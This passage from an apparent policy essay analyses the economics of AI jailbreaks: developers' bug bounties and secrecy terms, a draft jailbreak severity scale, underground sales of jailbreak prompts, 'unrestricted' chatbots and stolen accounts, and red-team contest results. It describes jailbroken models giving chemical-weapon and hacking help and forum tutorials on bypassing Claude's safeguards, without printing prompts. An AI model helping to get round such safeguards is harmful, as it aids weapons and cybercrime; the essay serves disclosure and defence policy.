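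A programme that pays nothing can still be worth using if it lets finders publish. A security consultant may win clients with a well-publicised finding, but a freelancer who lives on sales, as Toropov did, gets much less from being credited.

### What OpenAI's safety and security bounties leave out

OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems specific to AI that may not count as security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that causes someone's AI agent to leak their data. OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least half the time. One that works one time in ten would fail this test, although a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people could expect about 100 victims. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the effect is serious and the finder can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

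According to the essay, the programme had rewarded six reports as of June 2026, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's security bounty already had a maximum of $100,000, according to Quinn, much higher than the safety bounty's.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

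The new maximum is for security flaws, and nothing suggests that it extends to jailbreaks. Pogorelec describes rewards for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, and OpenAI mentioned the changes in a post about hardening its own systems. As of July 2024, the security programme's terms ruled out payment for jailbreaks unless they had a verifiable security impact on an OpenAI service. A jailbreak that also opened another customer's account might qualify, but OpenAI would be paying for the account access. OpenAI also excluded jailbreaks from its safety bounty.

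OpenAI's highest public reward for a jailbreak is therefore $50,000. That is more than its base reward for an ordinary critical flaw, so the company evidently doesn't regard all jailbreaks as minor. But it pays well only for one narrow class, and most other jailbreaks earn no reward.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks, and a third-party buyer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google pays at most $20,000 for AI flaws, even for attacks that steal a model's parameters. A state might pay millions for such an attack, so the bounty could hardly compete. However, an attack that relied on an ordinary software flaw might qualify for one of Google's larger rewards.

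SpaceXAI asks people to email model problems to its safety team. Barton-Cooper emailed the team in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they claim that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, and it has also invited reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on public forums. OpenAI provided a form in 2024 and promised not to take legal action over good-faith research on model problems. But these channels don't pay, and a finder who has been ignored once may not bother to report again for free.

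Finders can also sell lawfully to 0DIN, a third-party buyer of AI flaws. 0DIN lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for a flaw that exposes a model's weights. The price for weights is at least fifteen times higher, which fits the view that jailbreaks are plentiful and stolen weights are worth far more. Neither price would tempt a finder with a serious offer from a broker.

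### What 264 AI companies accept

Most AI companies are much smaller than these, and many have no reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on its website, and found none for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies.

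Piao and colleagues then recorded which AI problems those 48 companies accepted or excluded. To check their method, two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Not every company mentioned every problem, so the counts are small.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
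|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The companies were most willing to accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws, which are also the AI findings most likely to interest an exploit broker. Jailbreaks were among the least accepted. But the 27% figure is based on eleven companies, and the wider sample includes travel sites such as Priceline and Skyscanner, where a jailbroken chatbot would mostly cause embarrassment. The data also end in August 2025. They are better evidence of how the industry classifies AI problems than of how it treats the most dangerous jailbreaks.

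Piao and colleagues also found that, of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Legal protection varied more than price. A safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules, appeared in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. This matters because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. Without a safe harbour, a person who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaking the usage policy, and may decide not to report it.

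### Google's case for excluding jailbreaks

Google's position is stronger than its critics suggest. A bounty works well when the supply of flaws is limited and each payment removes one. If a model has an endless supply of jailbreaks, Google could pay for a thousand of them and the next attacker would find another almost as easily. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

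Paying for jailbreaks could even make things worse. Brown and Jaycox explained that Google's staff struggled to reproduce reports or tell whether two jailbreaks were the same. A finder could use an AI model to reword one jailbreak hundreds of times and claim a reward for each version. Apple already limits submissions because of AI-generated reports, even though its staff can check whether a software bug is real. Reviewing duplicate jailbreaks would leave Google's staff less time for flaws that expose other people's data.

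Google also distinguishes security flaws from abuse. A jailbreak ordinarily affects only the user's own session, while a security flaw lets an attacker affect someone else. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product, saying that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024, when it said model safety problems were poorly suited to a bounty because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

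Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must take so long. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, one good report can be worth much more than the single prompt it contains.

They also tried two of Google's reporting tools. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" brought no acknowledgement. On the second, a form for reporting unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked, so Google would receive a bad answer without the method that produced it.

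The reply is convincing about reporting, since Google could accept a description of a dangerous jailbreak without paying for it, as Anthropic does for hacking. It is weaker about payment, because blocking one class of jailbreaks doesn't help much if there are countless classes. Anthropic and OpenAI's current practice is a better answer to Google. Both companies set the questions in advance, which makes success easier to check, and pay the full amount only for universal jailbreaks, which rules out most trivial variations. They still have to decide whether a jailbreak is new, but for far fewer reports.

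Google's distinction between sessions doesn't settle the matter either, because it has no bearing on how dangerous jailbreaks are. The victims of a biological weapon would not be in the attacker's chat session. The distinction is still a good reason to keep jailbreaks out of a security programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written warning could later help a victim prove negligence. They cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later backed away from the bill. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI also offers the largest published bounty for a jailbreak.

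### How secrecy terms can cause withholding

Anthropic forbids participants in its biology programme to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. If a participant reports a jailbreak that also works on models from OpenAI and Google, Anthropic can fix its own model, but the other two companies might not learn about it. The non-disclosure agreement under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms likewise covered all prompts, answers and findings.

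A finder who keeps such an agreement reports the danger to one company but withholds it from others that could fix it, and from government agencies that might want to know that a widely used model gives out weapons advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position on telling other developers ambiguous. This ambiguity is probably enough to deter a cautious person with no lawyer.

The ambiguity also affects how much a jailbreak can earn. One that defeats both Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology safeguards could earn up to $85,000 if both companies paid for it, but a finder who has signed both agreements may be unable to submit it to one company without breaking a promise to the other.

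Secrecy also reduces the credit finders get for reporting. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they took part, which is less impressive than a conference talk about what they found. In the earlier invented example, selling a jailbreak was worth $21,000 to the finder and credit was worth $10,000. With a 50% chance of Anthropic's full $35,000, reporting is worth $27,500 with the credit and $17,500 without it, so the secrecy terms alone would make selling the better option for this finder.

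There are good reasons for some secrecy. A terrorist could use a working jailbreak for biological weapons the day it appeared online, and fixing it might take weeks. Publishing it after the fix could still expose other companies' models to attack or help people find a variation that the fix missed. Anthropic also needs to protect the details of its filters and its test questions, which point to the information it considers most dangerous.

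These risks justify keeping prompts and answers from the public, but are a much weaker reason to keep them from another developer's safety team, which has the same interest in secrecy. Anthropic accepts this for ordinary security flaws, promising in its security bounty policy never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

Developers can also share jailbreaks with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. The other companies in the example might therefore hear of the jailbreak if Anthropic tells its competitors how somebody broke its safeguards, but there are no public figures on how often members do this.

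Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This would prevent most of the withholding at little extra risk, if the recipients kept the details secure.

It is harder to establish whether the present terms drive many people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a user who was interested in the work but thought the agreement "a lot to ask". Such comments show that some people object, but not how many capable finders stayed away or what those people did instead.

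### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Jailbreaks have lacked a standard severity rating. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). It has published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

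The assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic may then raise that level, for instance if it has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it.

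Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have scored well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker gains nothing.

Anthropic designed the scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms, and has not attached prices to it. A developer could easily add them, for example by paying $2,000 for CJS-1 and tripling the reward at each level, up to $54,000 for CJS-4. Finders could then compare developers' offers and estimate their payment before handing anything over. If a developer scored a report too low, an outside expert could challenge the score using the same criteria.

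Measuring capability gain against existing tools would also keep bounties roughly in line with market prices. As other models caught up, a jailbreak would be worth less to a buyer, and its severity score would fall too.

The scale gives a jailbreak full marks for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would distort prices because buyers pay more for something nobody else has. Other things being equal, a bounty based on the total score would pay least for the jailbreaks most likely to attract a private buyer. A developer that used the scale for pricing should leave discoverability out or reverse its scoring.

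Anthropic has published criteria for grading hacking jailbreaks but currently pays nothing for them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI pay for biological jailbreaks, which they grade on rubrics that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers also have a reason to grade low, because admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They want published criteria for every kind of serious harm and, ideally, the option to appeal to an independent expert.

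### Unseen rejections and the proposed clearing house

Published terms give the size of a bounty but not the chance of receiving it. OpenAI's six safety rewards could have come from twelve reports, which would have given a finder a 50% chance of payment, or from 600, which would have given a 1% chance. Without a record of rejected reports, nobody outside the company can calculate the real figure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that the low number of rewards most likely reflects robust products, but also considers that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be trying to save money.

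People who never applied are even harder to count. Some lack the experience that a private programme asks for, and others won't sign the agreement. Anthropic also bars residents of countries under US sanctions from its security bounty. A skilled finder there might be able to sell to a local broker but have no legal way to collect the bounty. So the programmes' records could look good even though they leave out the finders most likely to sell.

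Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would fill some of these gaps. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them and grade them on a common scale. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. Participating developers would fund the bounties. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

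The model for coordinating reports of AI flaws is the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has handled reports of software flaws that affect several companies. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can decline to take part.

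A clearing house could make reporting pay better. If five developers each contributed $20,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all their models, the finder would receive $100,000, twice OpenAI's current maximum. The finder also wouldn't have to work out which agreement allowed which disclosure. The clearing house would do less for people who can't pass its identity checks. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, including some the developers hadn't yet fixed, so it would be an obvious target for the intelligence services that buy exploits.

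## What has been sold on underground markets since 2023

Hacking forums and Telegram channels are the easiest places to watch people trade AI findings without a developer's involvement. Sellers there offer jailbreak prompts, subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing, stolen or resold accounts, and attack tools built on a jailbroken model. News coverage often groups these together, which makes the trade in findings look larger than it is. A jailbreak prompt is a finding because the developer could act on it, but a stolen ChatGPT login is not. Nor is a chatbot running on an open-weight model without safeguards, since it contains nothing the model's developer doesn't already know.

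### Free prompts and the first paid services, 2023–2024

Free malicious chatbots appeared before paid ones. For *Malla*, a USENIX Security conference paper, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where members publish chatbots for others to use. They found 198 chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. The oldest on FlowGPT dated from 27 February 2023, about six weeks before the first paid service they found, which a Hack Forums member advertised on 12 April for ten of the forum's own tokens. Any visitor could see and copy the jailbreak prompts for 143 of the 198. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones.

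*Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web* (2024), from the security company Kaspersky, reports nearly 3,000 posts in 2023 about using ChatGPT for illegal purposes or about tools that rely on AI, with a peak in March. It also reports about the same number of posts advertising ChatGPT accounts. Jailbreaks account for only part of the first figure, which covers every kind of illegal use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Cybercrime Surge Revealed in 3000 Dark Web Posts*, a Kaspersky analyst describes people sharing jailbreaks on dark-web channels, whereas the accounts were mostly for sale.

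Paid services multiplied in the summer of 2023. Lin and colleagues used search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, and identified 25 that advertised malicious AI services. Eleven vendors offered 14 services. Most charged about $65 to $199 a month, although the seller of Evil-GPT charged $10 for the whole program. When Lin and colleagues tried to buy, seven sellers delivered and two gave them free samples. Three others, including the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT, took their cryptocurrency and sent nothing.

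WormGPT, the most notorious of these services, cost €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to its two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. That is less than Toropov charged Hacking Team for a single Flash exploit. Like Lin and colleagues, some of WormGPT's customers probably got nothing for their money, since other people complained on forums of the same treatment.

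By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Three of the other five failed because OpenAI retired the older models they depended on, much as routine code changes disable many software exploits. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so the market would have looked nearly intact to anyone counting them.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a farewell message from early sellers who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot. According to the message, the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. (Hughes and colleagues altered the wording slightly and left out the name to protect forum users.) They studied 97,895 forum threads on AI from November 2022 to December 2025, then added a sample running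 to July 2026. Discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced it.

### Jailbreak prompts

Group-IB has published a count of jailbreak listings, but its website and the underlying white paper describe the count differently. The website reports 251 requests and listings on dark-web forums by the end of the third quarter of 2025, almost twice the figure for all of 2024. In the white paper, *Weaponized AI* (2026), 251 appears to be the number of jailbreak posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, possibly with duplicates. The white paper also puts the total for the first three quarters of 2025 at almost the same level as 2024, which matches its quarterly figures of 106 in total for those nine months and 108 for all of 2024.

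The white paper's version is more believable because the quarterly figures support it. It implies about twelve posts a month across dark-web forums and Telegram, and growth of about 30% if the last quarter of 2025 matched the earlier ones. Some of those posts contained only a prompt and offered nothing for sale. By comparison, Group-IB counted 23,621 dark-web threads in 2025 with AI terms in the title.

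Instructions for jailbreaking a mainstream chatbot cost a one-off $30 or so, according to Group-IB's white paper. Subscriptions to services such as BRUTUS, which supply reusable templates for several companies' models, cost $50 to $200 a month, according to Group-IB's website. Hughes and colleagues found forum users saying that, since late 2024, working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. That is close to the ten days assumed in the earlier comparison of a jailbreak with an exploit. However, people had posted or passed around these jailbreaks, and one that its finder used quietly might last much longer.

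A jailbreak of the newest model ought to be worth the most, so the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 gave sellers an opportunity. ZeroFox found no offers on Telegram for a jailbreak of Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, though somebody there offered jailbreaks for nearly every other major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, without naming prices. One Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions within a day, and posted the complete file with an explanation instead of selling it. ZeroFox stopped collecting on 16 June, a week after the release and four days after Anthropic announced the US government's order suspending access. The missing offers are weaker evidence than the free posting, because a paid market had hardly any time to form.

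People still give away a lot of this material. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes self-styled experienced users sharing prompt templates and lessons from their experiments. Free sharing makes sense on a forum where most members are anonymous and many are cheats, because newcomers who give away something useful can earn the trust they need to sell something later.

### Subscriptions to "unrestricted" chatbots

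Security companies call a chatbot a "dark LLM" when its seller advertises it as free of restrictions. Group-IB found at least three active vendors, charging $30 to $200 a month, and thinks they probably have more than 1,000 customers altogether. A thousand customers would bring the vendors a combined $30,000 to $200,000 a month, before the cost of running the models. Even at the top of that range, the vendors would need more than two years to take in the $5 million that Crowdfense offers for one zero-click iPhone exploit chain.

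Subscribers get very different products. Group-IB tested one service, Nytheon AI, and confirmed that it answered without ethical restrictions. Its sellers describe it as a blend of open models running on their own machines. The seller of another service, Xanthorox, asked $300 a month and also promised a private model on local hardware. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, concluded from a technical analysis that Xanthorox actually passed requests to one or more mainstream models, apparently including Google's Gemini. This means that customers who were paying partly to avoid the big AI companies were still sending requests to at least one of them.

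At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho thought most criminal chatbots, like Xanthorox, resold jailbroken access to a commercial model. They had found no competitive model that criminals had trained themselves. A vendor who resells access needs a working jailbreak to stay in business, so the jailbreak is valuable to the vendor even though customers never see it.

Observers in 2026 describe a move towards open-weight models, which need no jailbreak once someone has removed their safeguards. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that forum users increasingly prefer these models because they are predictable and run privately, even though they perform worse. Sellers also have a reason to prefer them, because a product that depends on a jailbreak can stop working overnight, and running a private copy of an open model avoids that risk. The service Luciferus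 appeared on the Exploit forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports Sophos's low-confidence assessment that Luciferus probably runs on Alibaba's open Qwen model.

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University examined one of these businesses after its source code leaked. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes their findings. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. The product was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral that drew its answers from publicly available cybersecurity articles. Its operators had instructed it to play the part of an AI without restrictions. The advertised features, including automatic network scanning and the ability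 to generate viruses that change their own code, did not exist.

Perhaps 5% of users paid for something they could have assembled themselves. The researchers put prices for such "hacker AI" at $60 to $700 across the market. At the minimum price, this service's 200 customers would have brought in $12,000.

Brand names mean little in this market. The original WormGPT shut down in 2023, and many sellers have used the name since. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the modern versions share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial or open models such as Grok and Mixtral. Cato Networks, another security company, found a repackaged Grok on the forum BreachForums in February 2025, and Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) put the price of such systems at €60 a month. By 2026 ReliaQuest saw a WormGPT imitation at $15 or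 $50 a month, depending on the tier. These are different products, so the figures don't prove that prices fell. But sellers do face free competition from tools such as KawaiiGPT, which does much the same job and is available on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Most of the trade in accounts serves buyers who want an expensive service for less money, and has little to do with getting round safeguards. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, discussed the trade in an interview with the Financial Times, which 龙 reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*. Google's researchers had found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the AI company banned the first account.

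Some of the cheap access is stolen, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation for the identity company Okta. Malicious software on a victim's computer copies the small files that keep a user logged in, or an API key, a code that lets a program use a model at the owner's expense. One software architect was billed $25,000 for use they had never authorised, and another organisation lost nearly $1 million. Other resellers open large numbers of accounts to collect free credits. Poison Claude, a service that sold cheap access to Anthropic's models, relied on $100 credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users.

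Many of those users may have been ordinary programmers looking for a bargain. Kirk also thinks people in China, who can't use the leading American models directly, are very probably getting around the restrictions, and a reseller like Poison Claude would be one way to do that. So the 900 customers for cheap Claude are poor evidence of demand for forbidden answers.

The accounts that AI companies give vetted security professionals are a real substitute for a jailbreak, because they have fewer restrictions on hacking questions. ReliaQuest found a forum user selling such accounts. The price began at $140 and rose to $600, which the seller attributed to high demand. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts were genuine.

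If they were, the price shows how much some buyers value reliability. For $600, a buyer could get twenty sets of jailbreak instructions at $30 each, which would last nearly five months if each set worked for a week. Someone who buys the account instead must expect it to last at least that long or to be much easier to use. The developer also has a different problem, because repairing the model doesn't stop a criminal who has an approved defender's login. The developer would have to find and close the account.

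Stolen AI access can do serious damage even when the account has no special status. In September 2026, Anthropic described how criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company that owned the key may not have known, and an investigator tracing the activity would have reached that company first.

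### Attack tools built on a jailbroken model

The best-documented seller of an attack tool is a Russian speaker who uses the name Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces Trim's posts. On 13 March 2026, Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and published a free, detailed tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim said openly that the purpose was to earn trust as a newcomer. In the tutorial, Trim also told readers where to buy a Claude API key for $4.

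On 21 June, a hundred days later, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans a website for security weaknesses and produces a finished report in under ten minutes. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 with an open-weight model, GLM-5, and fourteen conventional scanning tools. Trim gave free access to the first fifty testers and asked for partners to help make money from it.

Maor calls the product commercially deployed and sees Trim as an early example of a wider trend. The evidence for commercial deployment is thin, since Maor reports no price and no sales. The person offering it is still handing out free keys and looking for business partners, and may never find a paying customer. Hughes and colleagues also give some reason to doubt the wider trend. Up to December 2025 they found no serious hacking tools for sale that incorporated a language model, and in 2026 they often saw people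 announce an AI-assisted program and then complain that they couldn't make money from it.

Trim gave the jailbreak methods to the whole forum, where Anthropic's hired monitors could also read them, and hoped to profit from a convenient program. Someone who regarded the jailbreaks as the valuable part would have kept them secret, as Toropov did with the Flash exploits. If Anthropic blocks those methods, Trim can look for others or rely more on GLM-5, and the fourteen conventional tools will still work.

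Some sellers also make money from a model's output. Hughes and colleagues found one who in 2023 charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real woman, or $75 for ninety. Customers of such a service never see the method and can't resell it. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, because the service can charge only as long as people find it hard to make the images themselves.

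### What the prices imply

These are advertised prices. Rapid7 warns that they are volatile and that fraud and rebranding distort them. Even one seller's prices can be inconsistent. For example, Luciferus cost $35 to $75 a month in its forum advertisement and $22 to $47 on its own website.

| Good | Year | Advertised price | What observers could confirm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions | 2025 | $30 once | That sellers offered them | Group-IB |
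| WormGPT, original | 2023 | €109 a month | 84 payments; one research team paid and got nothing | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | It worked, but on mainstream models | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $22–75 a month | It answered a request for malware; nobody tested the code | Markovic |
| "Hacker AI" services | 2026 | $60–700 | One had about 200 paying users and an ordinary open model | Kommersant |
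| Ordinary AI accounts | 2026 | Up to 97% off | Offers on dark-web markets | 龙 |
| Vetted defender's account | 2026 | $140–600 | Demand, but not that the accounts were genuine | ReliaQuest |

Sellers of exploits earn tens of thousands of dollars or more from a handful of customers, while the sellers here need hundreds of customers paying a few dozen dollars each. A secret sold to that many people soon leaks, which helps to keep the price down. At $30 a copy, a finder would need 1,167 buyers to match Anthropic's top reward for a biological jailbreak. Matching the $500 that 0DIN pays for a lesser jailbreak would take only 17 buyers, but any of them could post it publicly.

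Open forums therefore compete weakly for jailbreaks that a lawful buyer wants. They compete better where developers pay nothing. A hundred copies of a hacking jailbreak at $30 would bring in $3,000, while Anthropic's programme for such jailbreaks offers only credit. Even so, forum prices probably haven't drawn many finders away from reporting. Toropov had a record of reporting bugs before selling them. Nothing suggests that Trim, who claimed to depend on these methods for income, would otherwise have reported them to Anthropic.

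Rapid7 concludes that sellers make their money from packaging and access, and the other evidence mostly supports this. The service whose code leaked contained no secret. The subscription chatbots save customers from having to find a model and set it up, and the account sellers offer a discount. ReliaQuest also saw one developer asking between $1,500 and more than $8,000 for the labour of building complete AI products to order, far more than anyone on these forums seems to charge for a jailbreak.

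Xanthorox is a partial exception because it resells jailbroken access to Gemini, so it can't run without a jailbreak. But it can charge only for the lead that closed models have over open ones, which Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate at five to thirteen months on hacking tasks.

Fraud also holds prices down. Some sellers delivered nothing in 2023, and Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked increase in scams during 2026, generally fake offers of Claude access. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller chatbot brands as "scam-of-the-month" services. The operators of one website using the WormGPT name claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, or about $20,000 each. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt the figure, but if it were true, the operators would have made about a hundred times as much from investors as the original WormGPT is known to have made from customers.

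Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $200 to a buyer, and half the offers on a forum are fake. A buyer who can't tell which are real should pay no more than $100. Someone with a good jailbreak then has a reason to leave the forum and find a customer who already trusts them, and the average quality of the remaining offers falls. So even if prices on forums are low, prices elsewhere could be much higher.

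### What forum monitoring misses

Observers of open forums would have missed most of the exploit trade, including Toropov's sales, which became public only through a leak. The most reliable customer numbers in the AI trade also come from accidents (the leaked source code and Poison Claude's configuration mistake), but both businesses served many small customers. Nobody has yet leaked the records of a broker that sells jailbreaks to governments, if one exists.

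Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover forums anyone can join, leaving out invitation-only groups and people who communicate privately, and that those who use AI most effectively may have little reason to post about it. They argue against a large hidden success on the grounds that sellers of hacking tools like to show off and that forums usually produce guides and imitations once a method works. This argument is reasonable for small-time fraud but doesn't apply to an intelligence agency, which has no forum reputation to build.

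Anthropic has caught commercial spyware vendors misusing Claude, in addition to the state-sponsored groups mentioned earlier. These vendors already buy software exploits, so they would know how to buy a jailbreak privately. Someone reading forums would probably never learn of such a sale.

The choice of forums also limits what observers can find. Lin and colleagues deliberately concentrated on markets for malicious code, and Hughes and colleagues on communities interested in cybercrime. Both groups were poorly placed to notice someone selling a jailbreak for biological weapons, the sale Anthropic considered unlikely in its 2025 argument about black markets. The lack of such listings on hacking forums therefore only slightly supports Anthropic's argument.

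Even on the forums they cover, automated counts can miss new developments. Hughes and colleagues used software to sort threads by topic, but when they checked it against six forum sections entirely about AI, it failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads. They compensated by reading thousands of threads themselves. Companies that publish only a keyword count give readers no comparable check, and the confusion over Group-IB's 251 shows how easily the meaning of such a count can change between a white paper and a web page.

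Most of the observers also have something to sell. Group-IB's web page on jailbreaks ends by advertising the company's testing service, and Kirk's article recommends an Okta product. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Hughes and colleagues themselves lean towards scepticism about the AI industry's claims, and their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

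The most credible findings run against the interests of whoever reports them. Positive Technologies, TrendAI and Rapid7 would benefit if criminal AI were frightening, yet each describes products that are largely repackaged or fake. Hughes and colleagues concede that developers' safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder. ReliaQuest reaches the same conclusion from reading the forums, where one user complained that censorship had made GPT models unusable "for a long time now".

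## Red-team contests: the cost of finding a jailbreak and the gap in pay

Forum prices show what people pay for jailbreaks of doubtful quality, but not how much work a good one takes. Red-team contests, in which a developer invites outsiders to attack its model, are better evidence of that work because the organiser knows how many people took part, roughly how long they spent and how much it paid them.

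### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of the company's filters. The first was a two-month closed bounty programme in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. However, those filters cost too much to run and refused too many harmless requests.

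Anthropic then opened a cheaper version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer contained enough detail to pass. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

Anthropic judged only one of the four entries, from a team of two, to be a truly universal jailbreak, and called another borderline. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two entrants had combined several separate jailbreaks. Good jailbreaks were scarce in this contest, so the argument that jailbreaks are too plentiful to sell for much doesn't apply to every model.

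A buyer of such a jailbreak would still have work to do, and would probably need the seller's help with each new question. Participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Exploit buyers also pay for follow-on support, but they need it when software changes, whereas a jailbreak buyer would need it from the first day.

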